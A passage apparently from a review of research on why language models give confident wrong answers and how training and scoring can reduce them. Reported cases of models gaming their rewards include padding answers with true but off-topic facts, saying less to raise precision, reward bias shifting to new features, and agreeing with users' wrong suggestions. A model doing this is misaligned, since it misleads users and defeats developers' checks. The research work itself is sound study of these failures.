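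Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini averages −0.51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04.

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. They gave four models 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a check that had the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. They scored the results by ordinary accuracy and then, after telling the models the scoring rule, with the equivalent of a 1-point penalty for wrong answers.

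| Model | Accuracy without → with check | Score with stated penalty, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but a developer would reject it if they looked only at accuracy and adopt it if they scored answers with the penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. They guessed too often even though the penalty was in the prompt.

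This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the models' overconfidence, because no one retrained a model under the new scoring. The penalty also works only if each answer can be graded as right, wrong or an abstention, which doesn't fit a long answer with 40 true claims and two false ones, or a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1648".

A chart from OpenAI, reprinted in the 2025 paper, compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before this training, but less so afterwards. The chart covers only these internal probabilities, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's wording also became more confident.

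A guess can mislead without sounding boastful. Sadi and colleagues coded only 2.1% of wrong answers as assertive and put 73.2% in a middle category that includes plain statements. A reader who distrusts only emphatic language would miss most of the wrong answers.

Both explanations can be true, and an experiment could measure the effect of each. A developer would train four copies of one model, rewarding two for human approval and two for checked correctness. In each pair, "I don't know" would score the same as a wrong answer for one copy and better than a wrong answer for the other. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the copies that earn credit for abstaining should guess less, even when the correctness checks are perfect. If raters' taste for polish is the problem, the copies rewarded for approval should write more convincing wrong answers, whether or not they earn credit for abstaining.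 The results from Wen and colleagues' correctness-trained model can't be used to separate these effects, because its passage task required it to choose one of two answers and so didn't let it abstain.

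## Removing length and style from preference training

If training on people's choices leads a model to favor polish for its own sake, a developer can try to remove that preference from the training signal. The developer has to find out which surface features raise or lower the reward model's scores, then correct the reward model, the training pairs or the loss. A correction can make answers shorter or plainer without making them more accurate, so accuracy has to be measured separately from length and style.

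### Rewriting one feature at a time

A rewriting test can show which features a reward model responds to: change one feature of an answer and see which version scores higher.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because rewriting can introduce accidental changes, they compared the two rewrites and left out the original. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

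They tested four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork data, and three general models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists about as much as the models did, so the higher rate for lists does not show a worse bias. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only 12.6% of the list pairs, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness and an average of 39.4% over the five features.

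A tester needs to know both how often reward models choose flattering answers and how often they disagree with people on individual pairs, because judges with similar overall preferences can still disagree often. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges who each pick the flattering answer half the time, independently of each other, will disagree on about half the pairs.

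Some of this may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that the reward models seem to have exaggerated. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't retrain a reward model on balanced data, so the link to the original imbalance is only a correlation.

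### Repair with counterfactual examples

To reduce these biases, they created new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

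For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. This side effect is predictable because every new pair puts the feature in the losing answer. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by penalizing lists, when the aim was for lists to have no effect on the score. A balanced version would put the feature in the better answer in half of the new pairs and in the worse answer in the other half.

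Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed after the repair. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't use the repaired reward models to train a language model, so the effect on factual accuracy is unknown. They also measured success by agreement with people, who miss many factual errors. To target accuracy, they would have to use a fact check to choose the "better" answer in each new pair.

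### A length bias can run either way

*One Bias After Another* used mathematics problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing its final answer. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B solve each problem 100 times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the model write a longer version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the lengthened correct ones 477. The researchers then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

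The table also shows the results after a correction called nulling.

| Reward model | Right solution concise, before → after | Right solution verbose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (AllenAI) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (Skywork) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Skywork) | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
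| Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork) | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Only the older DeBERTa model does better with long solutions, and the AllenAI model has the strongest bias against them. Developers had trained the four newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Adding a length penalty to such a reward model without testing it first would make its bias worse. However, a small model wrote the long versions and may have added faulty steps, in which case some of their lower scores were deserved.

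Nulling works inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over the verbose right solutions and over the concise right ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length 1. The result, p, is a direction that roughly stands for wordiness. They then removed that direction from every answer:

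h_new = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the wordiness direction. After the subtraction, two answers that differ only along that direction get the same score. The method needs no retraining.

It narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions for all five models. The AllenAI model's gap fell from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa's gap almost vanished, but the model now picks the right solution about 46% of the time at either length, slightly below chance. Its earlier 84% came from favouring long answers, not from any ability to recognise correct mathematics. Removing a style bias leaves only whatever signal for truth the model already had.

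In a more practical test, a language model writes 64 solutions to each new problem and the reward model chooses one. Nulling raised the average accuracy of the chosen solutions only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. It slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a later version of the general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method had a larger effect on hedging. When the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 points on average. Nulling a "hedging" direction brought this penalty close to zero for most of the models. They still tended to prefer direct wording on questions they could answer, and tended to prefer the hedge on questions they got wrong, which is what a developer would want.

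The same method worked less well on flattery. On MMLU questions that the AllenAI model could answer, nulling reduced how often the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion from 50% to 36%. But on questions it couldn't answer, nulling also reduced how often it agreed with correct suggestions, from 83% to 37%.

### When a length penalty makes the facts worse

A simpler remedy is to subtract points for length during reinforcement learning. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the reward

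adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained the model four times at each of three penalties: λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the model lost 15 points of accuracy on trivia and became more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change.

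GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, became more precise when shorter, probably because the model could leave out the facts it was least certain of. An answer to a trivia question contains only one fact, but the model can still shorten it by dropping the hedge. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. That would explain the rise in confidence, but not all of the lost accuracy. Reading the answers that became wrong would show whether the model had dropped useful reasoning or guessed sooner.

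They call the general problem reward bias substitution. When a developer suppresses one feature that earns reward, training pressure moves to another that also does. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing answers can reliably detect this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can have good or bad effects depending on which language model it trains, but its score on a fixed set of answers is the same in both cases.

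One correction for length, from an earlier study, fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length over all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model is used to compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, three of them with a stronger bias than before the correction. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

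A survey of 30 published remedies found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 were shown to improve optimised answers, but their papers didn't report enough about side effects. Two of the survey's researchers also led *One Bias After Another*, and they counted their own nulling method among the five remedies that reduced quality. That method improved results with four of the five reward models they retested.

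They advise using the corrected reward model for training or for selecting answers, starting from at least two different language models, and reporting length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

### Correcting length in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so remedies change its loss or its pairs. Let Δ be the quantity in square brackets in the DPO loss, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The ordinary loss is −log σ(βΔ). Park and colleagues (2024) add a term for length:

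loss = −log σ( βΔ + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

Suppose α is 0.01 per token and training has just begun, so Δ is 0. Ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the length term, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. This method is one of the five in the survey with a reported fall in quality.

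SamPO (Lu et al., 2024) addresses a different effect of length. Δ adds up a contribution from every token, so a 135-token answer influences it more than a 60-token one. At each training step, SamPO picks a new random sample of 60 tokens from the longer answer and ignores the rest when computing the loss. The model still reads both answers in full.

Both methods correct for length only. A preference for headings, a warm tone or confident wording would survive them.

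### Pairs of equal content labelled at random

Tie training is meant to work for any style feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO teaches a model to favor an irrelevant feature. The chosen answers may have more of the feature on average. The feature may also be correlated with real quality, as when careful writers use more headings, so that training partly rewards the feature instead of the quality. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not fix either problem.

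Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, and to pick the winner at random. If m = βΔ is the model's preference for one of the two, the average loss on a tie is

−½ × [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2 or −2, so the model minimizes it by favoring neither style.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) identified the most helpful ties by choosing those on which the model had the strongest preference, since it learns nothing from a tie on which it is already indifferent. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B had to recommend the better of two hotels based on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in training but with worse ones in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the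 time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a similar test with emojis as the misleading feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

These are artificial tasks in which the researchers knew exactly what made one option better. The researchers didn't measure factual accuracy or show how to build reliable ties from ordinary preference data.

A reply to the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* accepts that training on ties can't take a model beyond the check used to judge the answers equal. Such training can still make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance. If someone spends an hour checking each tie, training can move the model away from one-minute impressions and towards one-hour judgments. But if the checker misses a false date in one of the two answers, assigning the preference label at random teaches the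 model to be indifferent to that error too.

### Style-debiased DPO

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied a setting with many near-ties. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had just been trained on. In each pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own attempt. About two-thirds of the attempts in one dataset and 85% in another were correct, so they differed from the reference answers only in style. Ordinary DPO still lowers the probability of these attempts, which makes the model less likely to state the correct fact as well as less likely to use that style.

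Their method has GPT-5 mini score how well each rejected answer agrees with the facts. If the answer is factually wrong, c = 1 and the pair keeps its usual direction. If only the style differs, c = 0 and the pair is reversed, so that the model's own answer wins:

loss = c × [ −log σ(βΔ) ] + (1 − c) × w × [ −log σ(−βΔ) ]

The weight is w = p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference. If two of five pairs differ in fact and the other three differ only in style, then p = 2/5 and w = 2/3. If each pair contributes one unit of style, and each factual pair also contributes one unit of fact, the totals before weighting are five units of style and two of fact.

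| Training | Fact | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on all five pairs | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinary DPO on the two factual pairs only | 2 | 2 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 2 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 |

Dropping the style-only pairs isn't enough, because the factual pairs differ in style as well. The reversed pairs are there to cancel that remainder.

The cancellation requires style to differ by about the same amount in every pair. If the style-only pairs contributed 1.5 units each, the total would be 2 − 3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = −1, and the model would learn the opposite style. The cancellation also holds only on average and only at the start of training, and it doesn't remove the credit style gets from appearing alongside correct facts. Labeling ties at random leaves some of the original style bias in place, but it doesn't require style to differ equally across pairs.

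The method also relies heavily on the judge. On multiple-choice questions about stories, GPT-5 mini put about 11% of the rejected answers in the "wrong" group when given only the two answers. The score used for training, which also drew on the story, put 33% there. Some of that gap reflects nuance and vague wording more than plain error. But any wrong answer that the judge misses goes into the reversed group, and training then makes the model more likely to produce it.

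### What happened to accuracy

For the story questions, the researchers further trained Llama-3-8B on text about 265 stories, then applied each method and asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the stories. Each result below comes from a single run.

| Training | Mean answer length at the end | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training only | 28 words | – | 56.2% |
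| Ordinary DPO | 15 words | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| SamPO | 2 words | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 382 words | 59.2% | 58.0% |

Style-debiased DPO scored highest here and made answers much longer, while ordinary DPO shortened them and lost accuracy. The style-debiased model usually recalled part of the story before choosing an option, which may have helped it find the answer. Ordinary DPO on the factually wrong pairs alone peaked at 56.1% with the same learning rate, so reversing the other pairs seems to matter.

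The gain is less certain than it appears, because 59.2% is the accuracy at the best of several points in training, picked using the test questions themselves. At the end of training, accuracy averaged 56.8% over three runs, only 0.6 points above the starting model. SamPO's gain of 1.1 points comes from one run and could also be due to chance, since the best results of the three style-debiased runs differed from each other by more than that.

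The evidence is stronger on AToKE, a set of questions about facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in a given year.

| Model | Extra training only | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO did the most harm to Qwen3, where 87% of the rejected answers were correct, and the least to Gemma4, where 27% were. This would be expected if the harm comes from making correct answers less likely. Each figure is from one run. GPT-5 mini both sorted the training pairs and graded the final answers, so any consistent mistake it makes could affect both.

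The improvement didn't extend to facts outside the training documents. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the Llama model's score fell from 45.9% to 43.8% after style-debiased DPO on the AToKE data, and from 44.4% to 41.8% after the story training. Accuracy rose where reference answers and a fact-checking judge supplied the correct information, and cancelling the style signal kept it from outweighing that information during training. The method also didn't make wrong answers easier to spot. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that when the model got a story question wrong, it typically gave a coherent but incorrect version, as confidently as when it was right.

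## Rewarding correct claims in training

A developer can check a model's claims during training and reward the correct ones. This gives the model information about which of its claims are true, which removing style from the training signal does not. A model can raise its factual precision, the obvious reward, without becoming more useful.

### Saying less, or changing the subject

A model can raise its precision by leaving things out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained small open models by rewarding only answers with no unsupported sentences. On questions about supplied documents, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 46% to 86%, but its answers shrank from 9.7 factual sentences to 4.6. If errors are independent, the figures from before training imply that each sentence was about 92% accurate. At that accuracy, shortening the answers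 to 4.6 sentences would by itself have raised the share to 69%, so more than half of the improvement may come from saying less.

A model can also output true facts about something other than the subject of the question. In an early experiment at Meta, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

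### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

To prevent both, Chen and colleagues proposed a reward with three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims, both counted by a faster version of VeriScore. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. Because it uses a logarithm, going from 5 correct claims to 10 earns more than going from 45 to 50. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

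Take a short answer with five correct claims out of five, and a long one with 40 out of 50.

| Part of the reward | 5 of 5 correct | 40 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| log(1 + F) | 1.792 | 3.714 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.821 |
| Precision and detail, λ = 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.156 |

On precision alone, the short answer scores 0.049 higher. The detail term reverses this once λ exceeds 0.049 / 1.922, or about 0.026. The relevance term can reverse it even when λ is 0, for example if μ is 0.1 and only the long answer beats the reference.

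The detail weight also determines how likely to be right a claim must be for adding it to raise the expected reward. For the 40-of-50 answer, the threshold is 78% with precision alone and about 70% with λ at 0.1. Once a model has used the well-known facts, many of the claims it could add will fall in that range.

### What the ablations exposed

With this approach, Llama-3.1-8B's precision, the share of its claims that were supported, rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on average over six sets of prompts. It also made 23% more correct claims per answer. The detail term did not cause this increase, because λ was set to 0 in this run. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

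Chen and colleagues also trained versions with other weights.

| λ | μ | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

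The version trained with λ = 0.01 and no relevance term had the highest precision and the second-highest number of correct claims. It also had the lowest win rate, because it padded its answers with true but general statements. A developer who tracked only precision and the number of correct claims would probably have picked it.

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed here. This may be partly because the score adds 1 to the denominator, so an answer whose only claim is correct scores just 0.5, while an answer with 20 claims, all correct, scores 0.95.

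The evaluation is limited because VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final precision figures, although with different underlying models, and no people checked the results. The relevance term also depends on which answer a language model prefers overall, so it could reintroduce the bias toward length and formatting that many such judges have.

Gains were smaller in an outside test. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training with a VeriScore reward of this form raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 and that of Qwen3-14B by 1.7 points, but slightly lowered it for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The paper promotes a competing method, so its version of the reward may not have been the best possible.

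### Why the DPO pairs had matched lengths

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a version with DPO on answers collected in advance. More precise answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, so DPO could have taught the model just to write less.

They therefore sampled ten answers to each prompt and considered only pairs whose lengths differed by about 10% or less. If the chosen answer had 200 words, the rejected one had to have between 182 and 222. They then took the pair with the largest difference in precision, and dropped the prompt if no difference exceeded 10 points.

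The resulting model had a precision of 67.8% and made 25.7 correct claims per answer, so matching the lengths avoided the loss of detail. But the model's win rate was only 37.8%, so matching the lengths did not ensure that its answers stayed helpful.

### Rewards built on what the model already knows

Counting correct claims gives a central fact the same weight as a trivial one, whereas a checklist can specify what a good answer should include. *From Refuse to Richness* used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to write a list of key points for each question. It compared a reward based on these lists with a variant of Meta's reward in which the precision term was all-or-nothing. These are Qwen3-4B's results on questions about supplied documents, as judged by a Gemini model.

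| What the reward covered | Fully supported answers | Factual sentences | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 9.7 | 0.65 |
| Support only | 86% | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 76% | 8.9 | 0.58 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 61% | 15.5 | 0.79 |
| Checklist only | 27% | 28.5 | 0.88 |

The last row looks much less accurate than the others mainly because its answers are longer. If errors are independent, all four trained versions were about 96% to 97% accurate per sentence. The choice of reward mainly affected how much the model wrote.

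A checklist can also include facts that the model doesn't have. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by building each list from the model's own answers. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the important claims that Wikipedia supported. If a new answer gets 12 of 20 listed facts right, contradicts three and omits five, its recall is 12/20 and its precision on the list is 12/15. A second model, trained on the verified and refuted claims, scores how likely each claim in the answer is to be true. The reward combines this score with recall and precision, and computing it during training requires no web searches.

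Rewarding both the truth score and the checklist raised precision without reducing recall. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-14B started with a precision of 44% and a recall of 66%. Rewarding only the truth score raised precision to 72% but cut recall to 37%. Rewarding only the checklist gave a precision of 42%. Rewarding both gave a precision of 55% and a recall of 68%.

This reward tends to make answers longer, and a refusal scores zero on the checklist. When Li and colleagues applied it to a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, recall on LongFact rose from 41% to 69%, while precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%. With K at 64, that is roughly 44 correct claims per answer instead of 26, but also about 10 false ones instead of 7. So although each claim was slightly more likely to be correct, a whole answer was probably more likely to contain an error. A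 language model chose the new answers 97.6% of the time, though its bias toward longer answers could explain some of that.

The method can't teach the model new facts. It could also reinforce the model's misconceptions, and the Wikipedia check reduces that risk only for claims that Wikipedia covers.

### All-or-nothing rewards checked against evidence

A simpler reward is 1 if a search finds nothing that contradicts the answer and 0 if it finds any contradiction. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that this reward is harder to exploit than a sliding score because a change of style earns no partial credit.

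But this reward gives the model a stronger incentive to say less than a reward based on precision would. Every uncertain claim lowers the chance of a perfect answer, and so lowers the expected reward, while an answer with no claims always scores 1. The reward also doesn't penalize vague statements that the retrieved documents neither support nor contradict.

A penalty in the training objective for drifting away from the original model keeps the answers informative. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. With a stronger penalty, most of the claims it removed were false. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims.

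The model also learned to abstain. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined 55.2% of the time when the prompt allowed "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to give its best guess, it was as accurate as before, so training hadn't removed its knowledge of the facts.

The model also stayed about as helpful, with its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score falling from 54.7 to 53.9. Training with VeriScore lowered the score to 42.2. The VeriScore reward seems to have lacked a relevance term, so the drop may reflect the problem found in Meta's ablations rather than a flaw in all sliding scores.

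### Training on short and long answers together

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on both short and long answers. A short answer earned 1 point if correct, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 if wrong. Like a penalty for wrong guesses, this sets a threshold, since guessing scores higher on average than refusing only if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. A long answer earned 1 point only if every claim was supported, and lost up to 0.2 points for giving little information.

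On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model was also more cautious with biographies, refusing about 30% of the requests. The share of correct claims in the biographies rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, but the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The researchers had removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which may be why the answers lost so much detail.

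The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals count as correct and could account for about 30 of those 44 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tried to restore detail by rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. This version wrote more but had the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. That didn't increase the number of claims, possibly because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers.

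Abstention depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction at test time, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. A developer who wants a model trained this way to abstain should keep the instruction in the system prompt.

### Rewards for well-calibrated confidence

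A developer can also reward a model for stating how likely it is to be right. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score. If q is the stated confidence, the score is log(q) when the answer is right and log(1 − q) when it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.61 |
| 95% | −0.93 |

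The expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

But such a rule can favor answers that are probably wrong. A claim that is only 5% likely to be true, stated with 5% confidence, has an expected score of −0.20, which is better than the score for a claim that is 70% likely to be true, stated with 70% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore combines a calibration score with a reward for being correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, for a particular class of scoring rules, this combination encourages both accurate answers and calibrated confidence.

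The scoring rule affects whether a model earns the most by giving its most probable answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the score subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², which is highest for its most probable answer. With a logarithmic penalty instead, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.31, while an answer the model knows is false, given with 0% confidence, earns 0.

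*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a logarithmic reward to long answers in which the model gives each sentence a confidence score from 0 to 10. The confidence reward penalises only scores that don't match the facts, not false sentences as such. Separate rewards keep the answers informative.

In one test, the models scored sentences in a fixed set of biographies, so only the confidence scores could change. The correlation between Llama-3-8B's scores and the sentences' accuracy rose from 0.01 before training to 0.65 after reinforcement learning, and the typical gap between the two fell from 24 percentage points to 4. When the trained models wrote their own answers, length and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The model can give a doubtful sentence a low score instead of abstaining, but the false sentences remain in the answer, so the reader has to use the scores.

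*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a way to train the wording of an answer rather than a numerical score. A person, or a model standing in for one, reads the text and estimates the probability of each possible answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If the reader gives the correct answer a 70% chance, the reward is −0.36, and at 20% it is −1.61. A misleading "certainly" therefore lowers the reward, but only if the stand-in interprets the word as real readers would.

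### Fewer errors or more informative signs

Training can help readers by reducing errors or by making them easier to recognise. Suppose a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100 and never hedges. One kind of training raises the number of right answers to 80 without adding hedges. Another leaves the number at 60 but teaches the model to hedge 32 of its 40 wrong answers and 6 of its right ones.

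| Model | Right answers | Unhedged answers that are right | AUROC of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Fewer errors | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Informative hedges | 60% | 87% | 0.85 |

An unhedged answer becomes more trustworthy in both cases, but only the last model's wording helps readers decide which answers to check. The same applies to polish. If a factuality reward halves the errors but the model still formats right and wrong answers alike, a polished answer is more likely to be correct than before. It is still no more likely to be correct than a plain answer from the same model.

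Most of the evidence on factuality rewards consists of precision, claim counts and win rates, which can't show whether polish has become informative about accuracy. The abstention results are more relevant because, after the all-or-nothing training, readers could infer more than before from whether the model attempted a question. However, that inference doesn't depend on the answer's layout or tone.

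Training may also make answer length indicate how much reliable information a model has. *Only Say What You Know* trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable steps out of its answer. Answers became 56% to 63% shorter, and F1 rose. When the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. Length therefore depended on how much of its reasoning the model labeled reliable. If those labels were always correct, a short answer would mean that the model had little reliable information about the subject, but its claims would be as accurate as those in a long one.

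A tester can find out whether errors have become rarer by measuring precision, correct claims and refusals before and after training. To find out whether length and polish have become more informative, the tester should also sample several answers to each question from both versions of the model and compute the AUROC of length, formatting and hedging as predictors of error within each question. The share of wrong answers that readers accept as correct (their false positive rate) would show whether the remaining errors are easier to catch.

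## Reducing error when the answer is generated

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt, the way the model picks its words, or what happens to a draft before anyone reads it. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to start there.

### Asking for a shorter answer

A word limit removes false claims and correct ones at nearly the same rate. Assuming one claim for every five words and the precision measured for GPT-4o's biographies, lowering the limit from 500 words to 200 removes about 6.4 false claims and 53.6 correct ones. Deleting 60 claims at random from the 500-word version would remove 5.7 false ones.

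The same instruction can also shorten some models' answers much more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a request for brief answers cut large models' median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' answers by only 15%. A tester should therefore record the length the model actually produces.

Limits do the most harm when the request contains a falsehood. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 300 such requests. One was for the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, though the car launched in 2012. The table shows how much each addition to the request raised the share of answers that treated the falsehood as fact.

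| Added to the request | Average rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A request to be brief | 2.2 |
| A format, such as a list | 3.3 |
| A writing style | 6.1 |
| A word limit | 8.9 |
| A hint to leave out extra explanation | 10.1 |
| All of these, plus background on the user's task | 32.6 |

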